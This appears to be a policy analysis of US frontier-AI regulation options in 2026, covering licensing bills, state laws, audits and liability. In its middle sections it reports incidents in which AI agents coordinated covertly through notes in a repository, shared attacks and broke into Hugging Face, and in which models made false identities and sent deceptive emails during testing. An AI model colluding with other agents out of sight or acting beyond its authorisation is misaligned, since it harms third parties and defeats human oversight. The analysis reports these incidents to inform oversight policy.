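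Under the accord, AI companies will hire auditors, which is easier than passing an audit. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies will also write the standards for their own controls. The accord resembles an audit law much more than a licence, except that no law requires companies to take part. It does, however, cover what models do inside a company, unlike June's restrictions on release.

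### Fewer customers, but no fewer developers

The government restricted who could use certain finished models, but never limited who could build a frontier model. Anthropic and OpenAI could continue training, and any other company with enough chips could start. The restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 lasted only two or three weeks. Mythos 5 stayed with about 100 organisations, but its developer had already intended to restrict it. The events of 2026 therefore provide evidence about approval before release, but almost none about whether the law could reserve frontier development for a few firms.

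The restrictions also did not bind developers abroad. In mid-July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 and beat both on at least one independent benchmark, according to Quartz. Sacks called its performance "concerning" and wrote: "This is how you lose the AI race." If Chinese open models trail by four months, as Epoch AI estimated in May, delays of 13 and 19 days shorten the American lead by between a ninth and a sixth.

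Those delays were short compared with a typical FDA drug review, which takes about ten months. But withdrawing a product does more damage than delaying its release for the same number of days, because customers have already built it into their work. A business that relied on Fable 5 had no time to prepare a replacement and couldn't know how long it would need one.

### Whether the restrictions made anyone safer

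The Fable order could have improved safety in two ways. It may have made Anthropic strengthen the model's safeguards sooner, and it gave the government some time to repair its own systems. To judge these benefits, researchers would need to compare how easily people could get past the safeguards before 12 June and after 1 July, and to know which flaws officials fixed in those 19 days. Without that information, any estimate of the benefit is a guess. The benefit was probably small if Anthropic was right that other public models could do the same things. Anthropic had a commercial reason to say so, but the outside experts who agreed with it make the claim more credible.

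Anthropic's own restriction of Mythos Preview probably did more. It gave selected defenders about five months to prepare before a Chinese open model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic restricted the model without being ordered to, which is evidence that a developer will sometimes accept a commercial sacrifice to protect people who aren't its customers, although it also had a business reason to work with the biggest potential victims of hacking.

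Restrictions on releases did not address a danger that was developing inside OpenAI while officials were deciding which customers could have GPT-5.6. OpenAI's researchers later traced the July break-in at Hugging Face back to early May. Nolan recounts that agents evaluating an unreleased model had trouble with their security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board, where the agents shared partial attacks and divided up the work. Anderljung and colleagues had given internal use as a reason to license training as well as release, and this incident supports their argument.

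The unpublished framework might help a little here. Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during a review, which Nolan takes to mean the developer's own staff. But a company submits a model when it is almost ready to launch, and OpenAI's agents began coordinating about two months before the break-in.

A test of what users can make a model do may also miss what it does without being asked. In July the British AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created false identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given them internet access and turned off important safeguards, so customers might not see the same behaviour. Still, the American government had by then allowed at least a limited release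 of both models. Its classified tests cover hacking ability, not whether a model stays within its instructions.

### Who gained and who lost

In the short run, the restrictions hurt two of the strongest incumbents. Anthropic lost all sales of Fable 5 for 19 days, and OpenAI lost nearly two weeks of general sales of a new model, while their competitors could keep selling. This suggests that the government was not simply trying to protect established developers.

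The secret framework is more likely to favour them. A company that has read it can plan a launch around the review and knows roughly what officials want. A start-up has to guess whether its model is covered, and that may lead an investor to choose a safer investment. The 28 organisations presented this harm as a risk and didn't name a developer that had lost money or customers because of it. The framework is voluntary and new, so the disadvantage may be small so far.

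Early access matters to the users of AI too. An approved bank could use Mythos 5 to search its software for flaws, while a small security firm without approval had to protect its clients with weaker tools. This inequality existed before government control, since Anthropic and OpenAI had also favoured large customers when they decided who got access. Government control added a political risk. Conner imagines a president allowing the Republican National Committee to use a powerful model before an election and refusing the Democrats. He has no evidence that this has happened, but under secret rules the party refused access might never find out.

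### What the secrecy hides

In Lawfare, Conner lists basic questions still open in October: which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether a developer under review can share its model with foreign governments. Outsiders also can't tell what happens to a company that declines to take part or, most important for judging whether prior approval works, whether a review has ever found a danger the developer had missed.

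The administration has a fair reason to keep detailed test questions secret, since they could help attackers and developers could train their models to pass them. But that doesn't explain why the general criteria are secret. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling".

The Atlantic Council suggests keeping technical details classified while publishing the criteria for restricting a model, the notice a company would get and how it could appeal. It also wants Congress to require written evidence of broad, ongoing harm before the government suspends a model already on sale. The relevant congressional committees would receive that evidence within 48 hours, and the order would lapse after 30 days unless officials produced new evidence. Under these rules, the government might still have shut down Fable 5, but Anthropic could have contested its reasons, and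 Congress would have seen them by 14 June.

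## Choosing between a licence and rules that leave entry open

Congress could pass a licensing law that gives the secret reviews of 2026 a legal basis, or it could choose rules that let developers start work without permission. The options differ in who acts, whether that happens before or after a release, and what a developer risks by disobeying.

Hashim and colleagues count three serious federal bills on frontier AI as of 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. Congress has passed none of them. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that no AI bill that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor. Bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the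 sponsors will almost certainly have to start again.

### Approval before release: the MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system for advanced models. Independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government recognises, would evaluate a model, and the developer couldn't release it without approval.

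Senators Josh Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed something similar in 2025. Biometric Update reported that their bill would have required developers above a compute threshold to submit models to a Department of Energy testing programme before putting them on the market.

The main weakness of approval before release is that it comes too late to prevent incidents during internal testing, such as the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. Schiff seems to recognise this danger. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard.

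Private testing could also create a second queue. If only three organisations are good enough to test a frontier model, the biggest developers will probably book most of their time in advance. A newcomer would have to wait for a tester before it could begin its application. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring verifiers to keep some time free for new clients.

### Government evaluators inside companies: the SAFE AI Act

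The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of it on 19 November. It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act would include civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

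Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. MONITOR is stricter in requiring approval for every release, but SAFE would give the government more oversight inside the company, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills.

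SAFE would also let CAISI make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or how fast they increase development resources. CAISI could require a set level of human oversight too, and so in effect ban fully automated AI research. In Gan's scenario, a strict common limit on pace reduced the risk of catastrophe far more than removing a competitor did.

But a badly designed limit could protect incumbents. Suppose the leader's best model scores 170 on a capability index, a newcomer's scores 160, and CAISI lets each developer gain 10 points a year. The newcomer can never catch up. If CAISI instead set a ceiling of 180 for everybody, the newcomer could catch up within two years while the frontier moved no faster.

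According to Hashim and colleagues, the biggest problem is delay. The Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start, which means December 2028 if Congress passed the bill in June 2027. By comparison, OpenAI went from GPT-5.5 Pro to GPT-6.2 Astra in about seven months.

SAFE also needs a lot of staff. Stationing 12 evaluators at each of five developers would take 60 people. At $250,000 each, they would cost $15 million a year, one and a half times CAISI's whole budget. Evaluators may come to see things as the company does. American regulators already station examiners inside the largest banks. In 2009, the finance professor David Beim reviewed the New York Federal Reserve's supervision and found that its examiners had often deferred to the banks. Moving evaluators between companies would help, though they would lose some of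 what they had learned about each one.

### Outside auditors and a power to block: the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would let developers release models without waiting for approval. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) dates the first version, H.R. 9925, to 23 July. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* places it only seven weeks after the June discussion draft.

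Under the July text in the House of Representatives, every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model by its release and tell the government about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. A large developer would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether it followed the framework. A very large developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation to judge at least every six months whether the framework was good enough. Most violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

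The July bill includes a licence for the verifiers. The Commerce Department would check their independence and methods, and could take away their licences. Large developers would have to register and pay a fee, but the bill gives the department no power to turn them down.

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary's first order could last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Disobeying would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for ten years. The developer could get a hearing within 30 days of applying, but it couldn't challenge the order in court until the order became final, except on constitutional grounds.

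This procedure would be the only way for anyone in the government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Had it been in force, officials couldn't have cited that risk to justify an export order against Fable 5, though they might have cited a different reason.

Trahan has since revised the bill, which still relies on outside verifiers and gives the government power to block a model. Obernolte had not formally joined the new version by 4 December, although the two were still talking. The clearest change is that the revised bill leaves stronger state laws alone. The July version would have barred states from placing new duties on AI developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, quoted in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*,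 wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Otherwise there could have been a gap of up to a year before federal safety frameworks were due.

The revised bill still sets no binding federal safety standards. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups had asked the Senate to have the government, not AI companies, set mandatory standards. The July text gives verifiers a loose test, under which a developer's precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion of benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model could pass, even though the people harmed might get few of the benefits.

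Developers would also choose and pay their verifiers, which encourages leniency. Suppose a verifier has three clients that each pay it $10 million a year. If a strict report has a 50 percent chance of driving a client away, it costs the verifier $5 million on average. If the verifier passes a bad framework and the department finds out, the verifier loses its licence and all $30 million. Leniency is therefore more profitable unless the department catches more than one bad report in six. The department could order a fresh assessment at any time, but it would need its own experts to know when to do so. Assigning verifiers to developers at random, which worked for pollution auditors in Gujarat, would weaken the incentive further.

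### Published frameworks and incident reports: the state laws

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that require published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents. California's has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. CSIS sees an emerging consensus on published frameworks among the states and abroad.

State officials mostly act after something has gone wrong. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $20 billion of annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes, so the fine matters less than the publicity.

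The larger weakness is that each developer writes its own framework, so a company that promises little can keep its promise and still be careless. The laws also focus on catastrophes. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the California and New York laws require the deaths, injuries or damage to come from a single incident. Ten thousand separate AI-assisted frauds of $200,000 each would cost their victims $2 billion without meeting that requirement.

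Federal legislation could still displace these laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that the June draft could override all three. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought the potential override made it harmful on balance as written. The narrower July version changed his mind, and he called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction".

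### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license private firms to regulate AI companies. The government would set the outcomes these regulators had to achieve, check the results, and revoke the licence of any regulator that failed. Each AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator and obey its rules, but could choose which one.

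Suppose the government allows no more than ten unauthorised actions per million tasks by AI agents. One private regulator meets the target by monitoring agents constantly, which costs $5 million per developer. Another meets it by testing agents before release, which costs $8 million. Developers will choose the first, and the second will look for a cheaper method. Competition therefore makes safety cheaper, and officials don't have to know in advance which method works best.

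This depends on being able to measure the outcome. Officials can count unauthorised actions, but they can't wait for catastrophes to find out which regulator is lax. If a good regulator leaves a 0.1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe and a lax one leaves 1 percent, the good one has a 99 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe for ten years, and the lax one still has a 90 percent chance. The lax regulator will probably also be cheaper and attract more customers. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage investments and many of their top ratings proved worthless.

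The July FRONTIER Act included part of the idea. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent AI oversight, praised it for creating a competitive market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". But the bill would have protected verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so a verifier would have had little to lose besides its licence.

### Ball's certificates and audits

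Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes voluntary private oversight. Private bodies, authorised and supervised by the government, would certify developers that applied. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that their customers caused by misusing their models. Other developers could operate without a certificate but would still face those lawsuits.

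The value of the certificate depends on how much a developer fears being sued. If certification costs $5 million a year, a company that expects $30 million of misuse claims will want it, but one that expects $2 million won't. The most reckless developer may not care about being sued, especially if a serious claim would bankrupt it anyway. Certifiers would also have a reason to compete on leniency, and a lenient certificate would do extra damage because it would take away victims' right to sue the developer. Victims could still sue the customer who misused the model, but a customer who commits fraud, for example, may be abroad or have no money.

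In June 2026 Ball proposed auditing laboratories instead of licensing models. He and Ramakrishnan had already argued that many of the dangers lie in how a company works. An auditor can check how well a company protects its weights or supervises its own agents, and might have found the notes that OpenAI's agents were leaving one another. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment supported the July FRONTIER Act partly because he expected outside evaluation to give real insight into companies and their internal use of AI.

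An audit doesn't stop anything unless a bad result has consequences. Regulators, customers or insurers could impose them, but if none did, a company could pay for a critical report and ignore it. Yearly audits can also miss a danger that develops in weeks.

### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Under strict liability, a developer pays for certain harms even if it took reasonable care. Victims sue after the harm and don't need to prove negligence, which would be hard for outsiders who can't examine the model or the company's records. The SAFE AI draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. For example, if an AI agent broke into someone's computers, that person could claim compensation from its developer.

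Liability addresses externalities directly and leaves entry open, since nobody needs permission to build a model. The Institute for Security and Technology argued that liability for severe harms would create consequences for breaching the other duties in OpenAI's proposed law, if there was no blanket protection from lawsuits. This position conflicts with Ball's 2025 plan, which rewards certification with protection from some lawsuits.

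The main weakness of liability is that damages can exceed anything a developer can pay. Compulsory insurance helps because the insurer has its own money at stake before any harm happens. It can inspect the developer, demand better security and charge a careless company more. But a $1 trillion catastrophe would exceed the combined capital of the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers and had roughly $700 billion in 2025. The United States requires nuclear plants to carry insurance, and their operators share a pool that brings the total cover to about $16 billion per accident. The law caps their liability at that amount and leaves Congress to decide what happens beyond it.

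In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way to make developers pay for uninsurable risks before a catastrophe. Courts would award extra damages when a smaller accident could easily have been much worse. If an AI failure did $10 million of damage but had a one-in-1,000 chance of doing $100 billion, the court would add $100 million for that risk. This would encourage caution early, but judges and juries would have to estimate probabilities that even experts disagree about. Developers might also try harder to hide near misses.

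### Relying on existing law

Some opponents of licensing think the law already covers most harms from AI. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses a chatbot. Consumers can sue over defective products, and regulators can act against deceptive advertising. These rules don't require a definition of a frontier model, cost a careful start-up very little, and apply to people in the country who misuse foreign or open-weight models. Courts can also learn from actual cases rather than guess which dangers will matter, as legislators have to.

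Existing law works best when a person did something wrong, someone suffered a visible loss, and money can compensate for it. It fits AI agents less well. The main federal law against hacking, for example, punishes people who intentionally break into computers, but an agent may break into one without anybody intending it. Lawsuits also come only after the harm, as they did against Character.AI.

### Building capacity first

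Bullock has also argued for building the state's capacity before restricting anything. The government would first hire experts, develop tests and secure a reliable supply of information about what developers are doing. It could then act quickly if it found a serious danger. Nearly every other option needs the same people and tests, so this investment wouldn't be wasted if Congress later chose a different rule. By contrast, a licensing system adopted too early could write today's mistaken guesses into law and give companies an interest in keeping them there.

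The Institute for Security and Technology's analysis supports this order. The institute found that a requirement to test models before release can be enforced only as far as CAISI's capacity allows. The extra money in the June House draft would have paid for about 400 people, ten times as many as CAISI can afford now.

Building capacity takes years, and AI may advance too fast for the government to wait that long. An agency also can't do much without the power to require information from companies and act on it. Congress could address this by pairing the new staff with compulsory incident reports and a narrow emergency power. Bullock's support for the July FRONTIER Act suggests he doesn't see building capacity as a reason to postpone all legislation.

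### How the options compare

The comparison assumes that Congress or a state adopts each option alone. The ratings are rough because a low threshold or a slow agency could make a light rule burdensome.

| Option | Barrier to entry | Reach over open-weight and foreign models | Harms covered | Government capacity needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release (MONITOR) | High if reviews are slow | Can stop American open releases, but not foreign ones | Dangers that tests find before release | High |
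| Evaluators inside companies (SAFE AI) | High, especially with growth limits | Same | Dangers in internal use and release; harm to third parties | Very high |
| Outside verifiers and a power to block (FRONTIER) | Low for small developers | Can halt an American model, but not recall copies | Catastrophic risks | Fairly high |
| Published frameworks (state laws) | Low | Mostly American developers | Catastrophic risks that developers disclose | Low |
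| Regulatory markets | Moderate | Companies the state can compel to take part | Harms common enough to measure | High |
| Voluntary certification (Ball, 2025) | Low | Only developers that apply | Whatever certifiers check | Moderate |
| Laboratory audits (Ball, 2026) | Low to moderate | Mostly American laboratories | Failures inside the company | Moderate |
| Strict liability and insurance | Moderate, or high if insurers refuse newcomers | Weak against anonymous or foreign developers | Harm to others, up to what the developer and insurer can pay | Low, apart from courts |
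| Existing law | Lowest | Domestic users of any model | Harm that victims can prove | Low |
| Capacity first (Bullock) | None at first | Officials can test any published model | None directly | High |

None of the options can recall a foreign model that people have already downloaded. Under FRONTIER's July text, an emergency order would also have covered later models trained largely on the blocked model's answers, but the government would still have had to find whoever trained them and enforce the order.

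### A new laboratory with $200 million

Suppose a new American laboratory has raised $200 million, spends $100 million a year and has trained a model near the frontier. At recent prices, it would cross the 10^26 FLOP threshold only if it spent about half its money on a single training run. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came close to the frontier with far less compute, so the laboratory might not need such a large run. If it stayed below the threshold, neither the California law nor the July FRONTIER Act would cover it.

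If the laboratory did cross the threshold, the July FRONTIER Act would put it in the lowest tier because it had spent less than $1 billion. It would have to publish a report on its model and report serious incidents, but wouldn't need an audit. Two employees could probably do this for $500,000 a year, or 0.5 percent of the laboratory's spending. The Commerce Secretary could still suspend the model in an emergency. California's law would impose similarly light duties.

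A licence could cost the laboratory far more. If approval took six months and required $40 million of tests, lawyers and security, the laboratory would also spend $50 million on running costs while it waited. It would therefore spend $90 million, or 45 percent of all its money, before it could sell anything. If the regulator decided in six weeks and the tests cost $5 million, the total would be about $17 million, or 8 percent. MONITOR's effect on competition would therefore depend heavily on how quickly the regulator decided and who paid for the tests.

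Under SAFE, the laboratory might have to wait for evaluators even before using the model in its own research. A limit on growth would be hard to apply to its first model, because there would be no earlier one to compare it with. CAISI could limit the laboratory's chips instead, but if every developer could only double its chips each year, the ratio between the leaders' chips and the laboratory's would stay the same.

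Compulsory insurance could also be expensive. Suppose the law requires $1 billion of cover and the insurer expects a 1 percent chance each year of paying all of it. Claims would average $10 million a year, and with the insurer's costs and profit the premium might be $15 million. That is 15 percent of yearly spending for a laboratory that spends $100 million, but less than a tenth of 1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. An insurer might also refuse to cover a laboratory with no safety record.

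Under voluntary certification, the laboratory could choose whether to be certified. It would have few customers who could misuse its model, so it would probably skip certification at first to save money, unless those customers insisted on a certificate. Under existing law, it would pay only for ordinary legal advice.

The rules that are least expensive for this laboratory also require the least checking of its model, which may be nearly as dangerous as a larger company's. This matters most if the laboratory plans to publish the weights. Under MONITOR or SAFE, someone outside the company would test the model before release, if the law covered a developer this small. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the laboratory would only have to publish its report by the day of release, and a suspension order the next morning would be too late for copies people had already downloaded.
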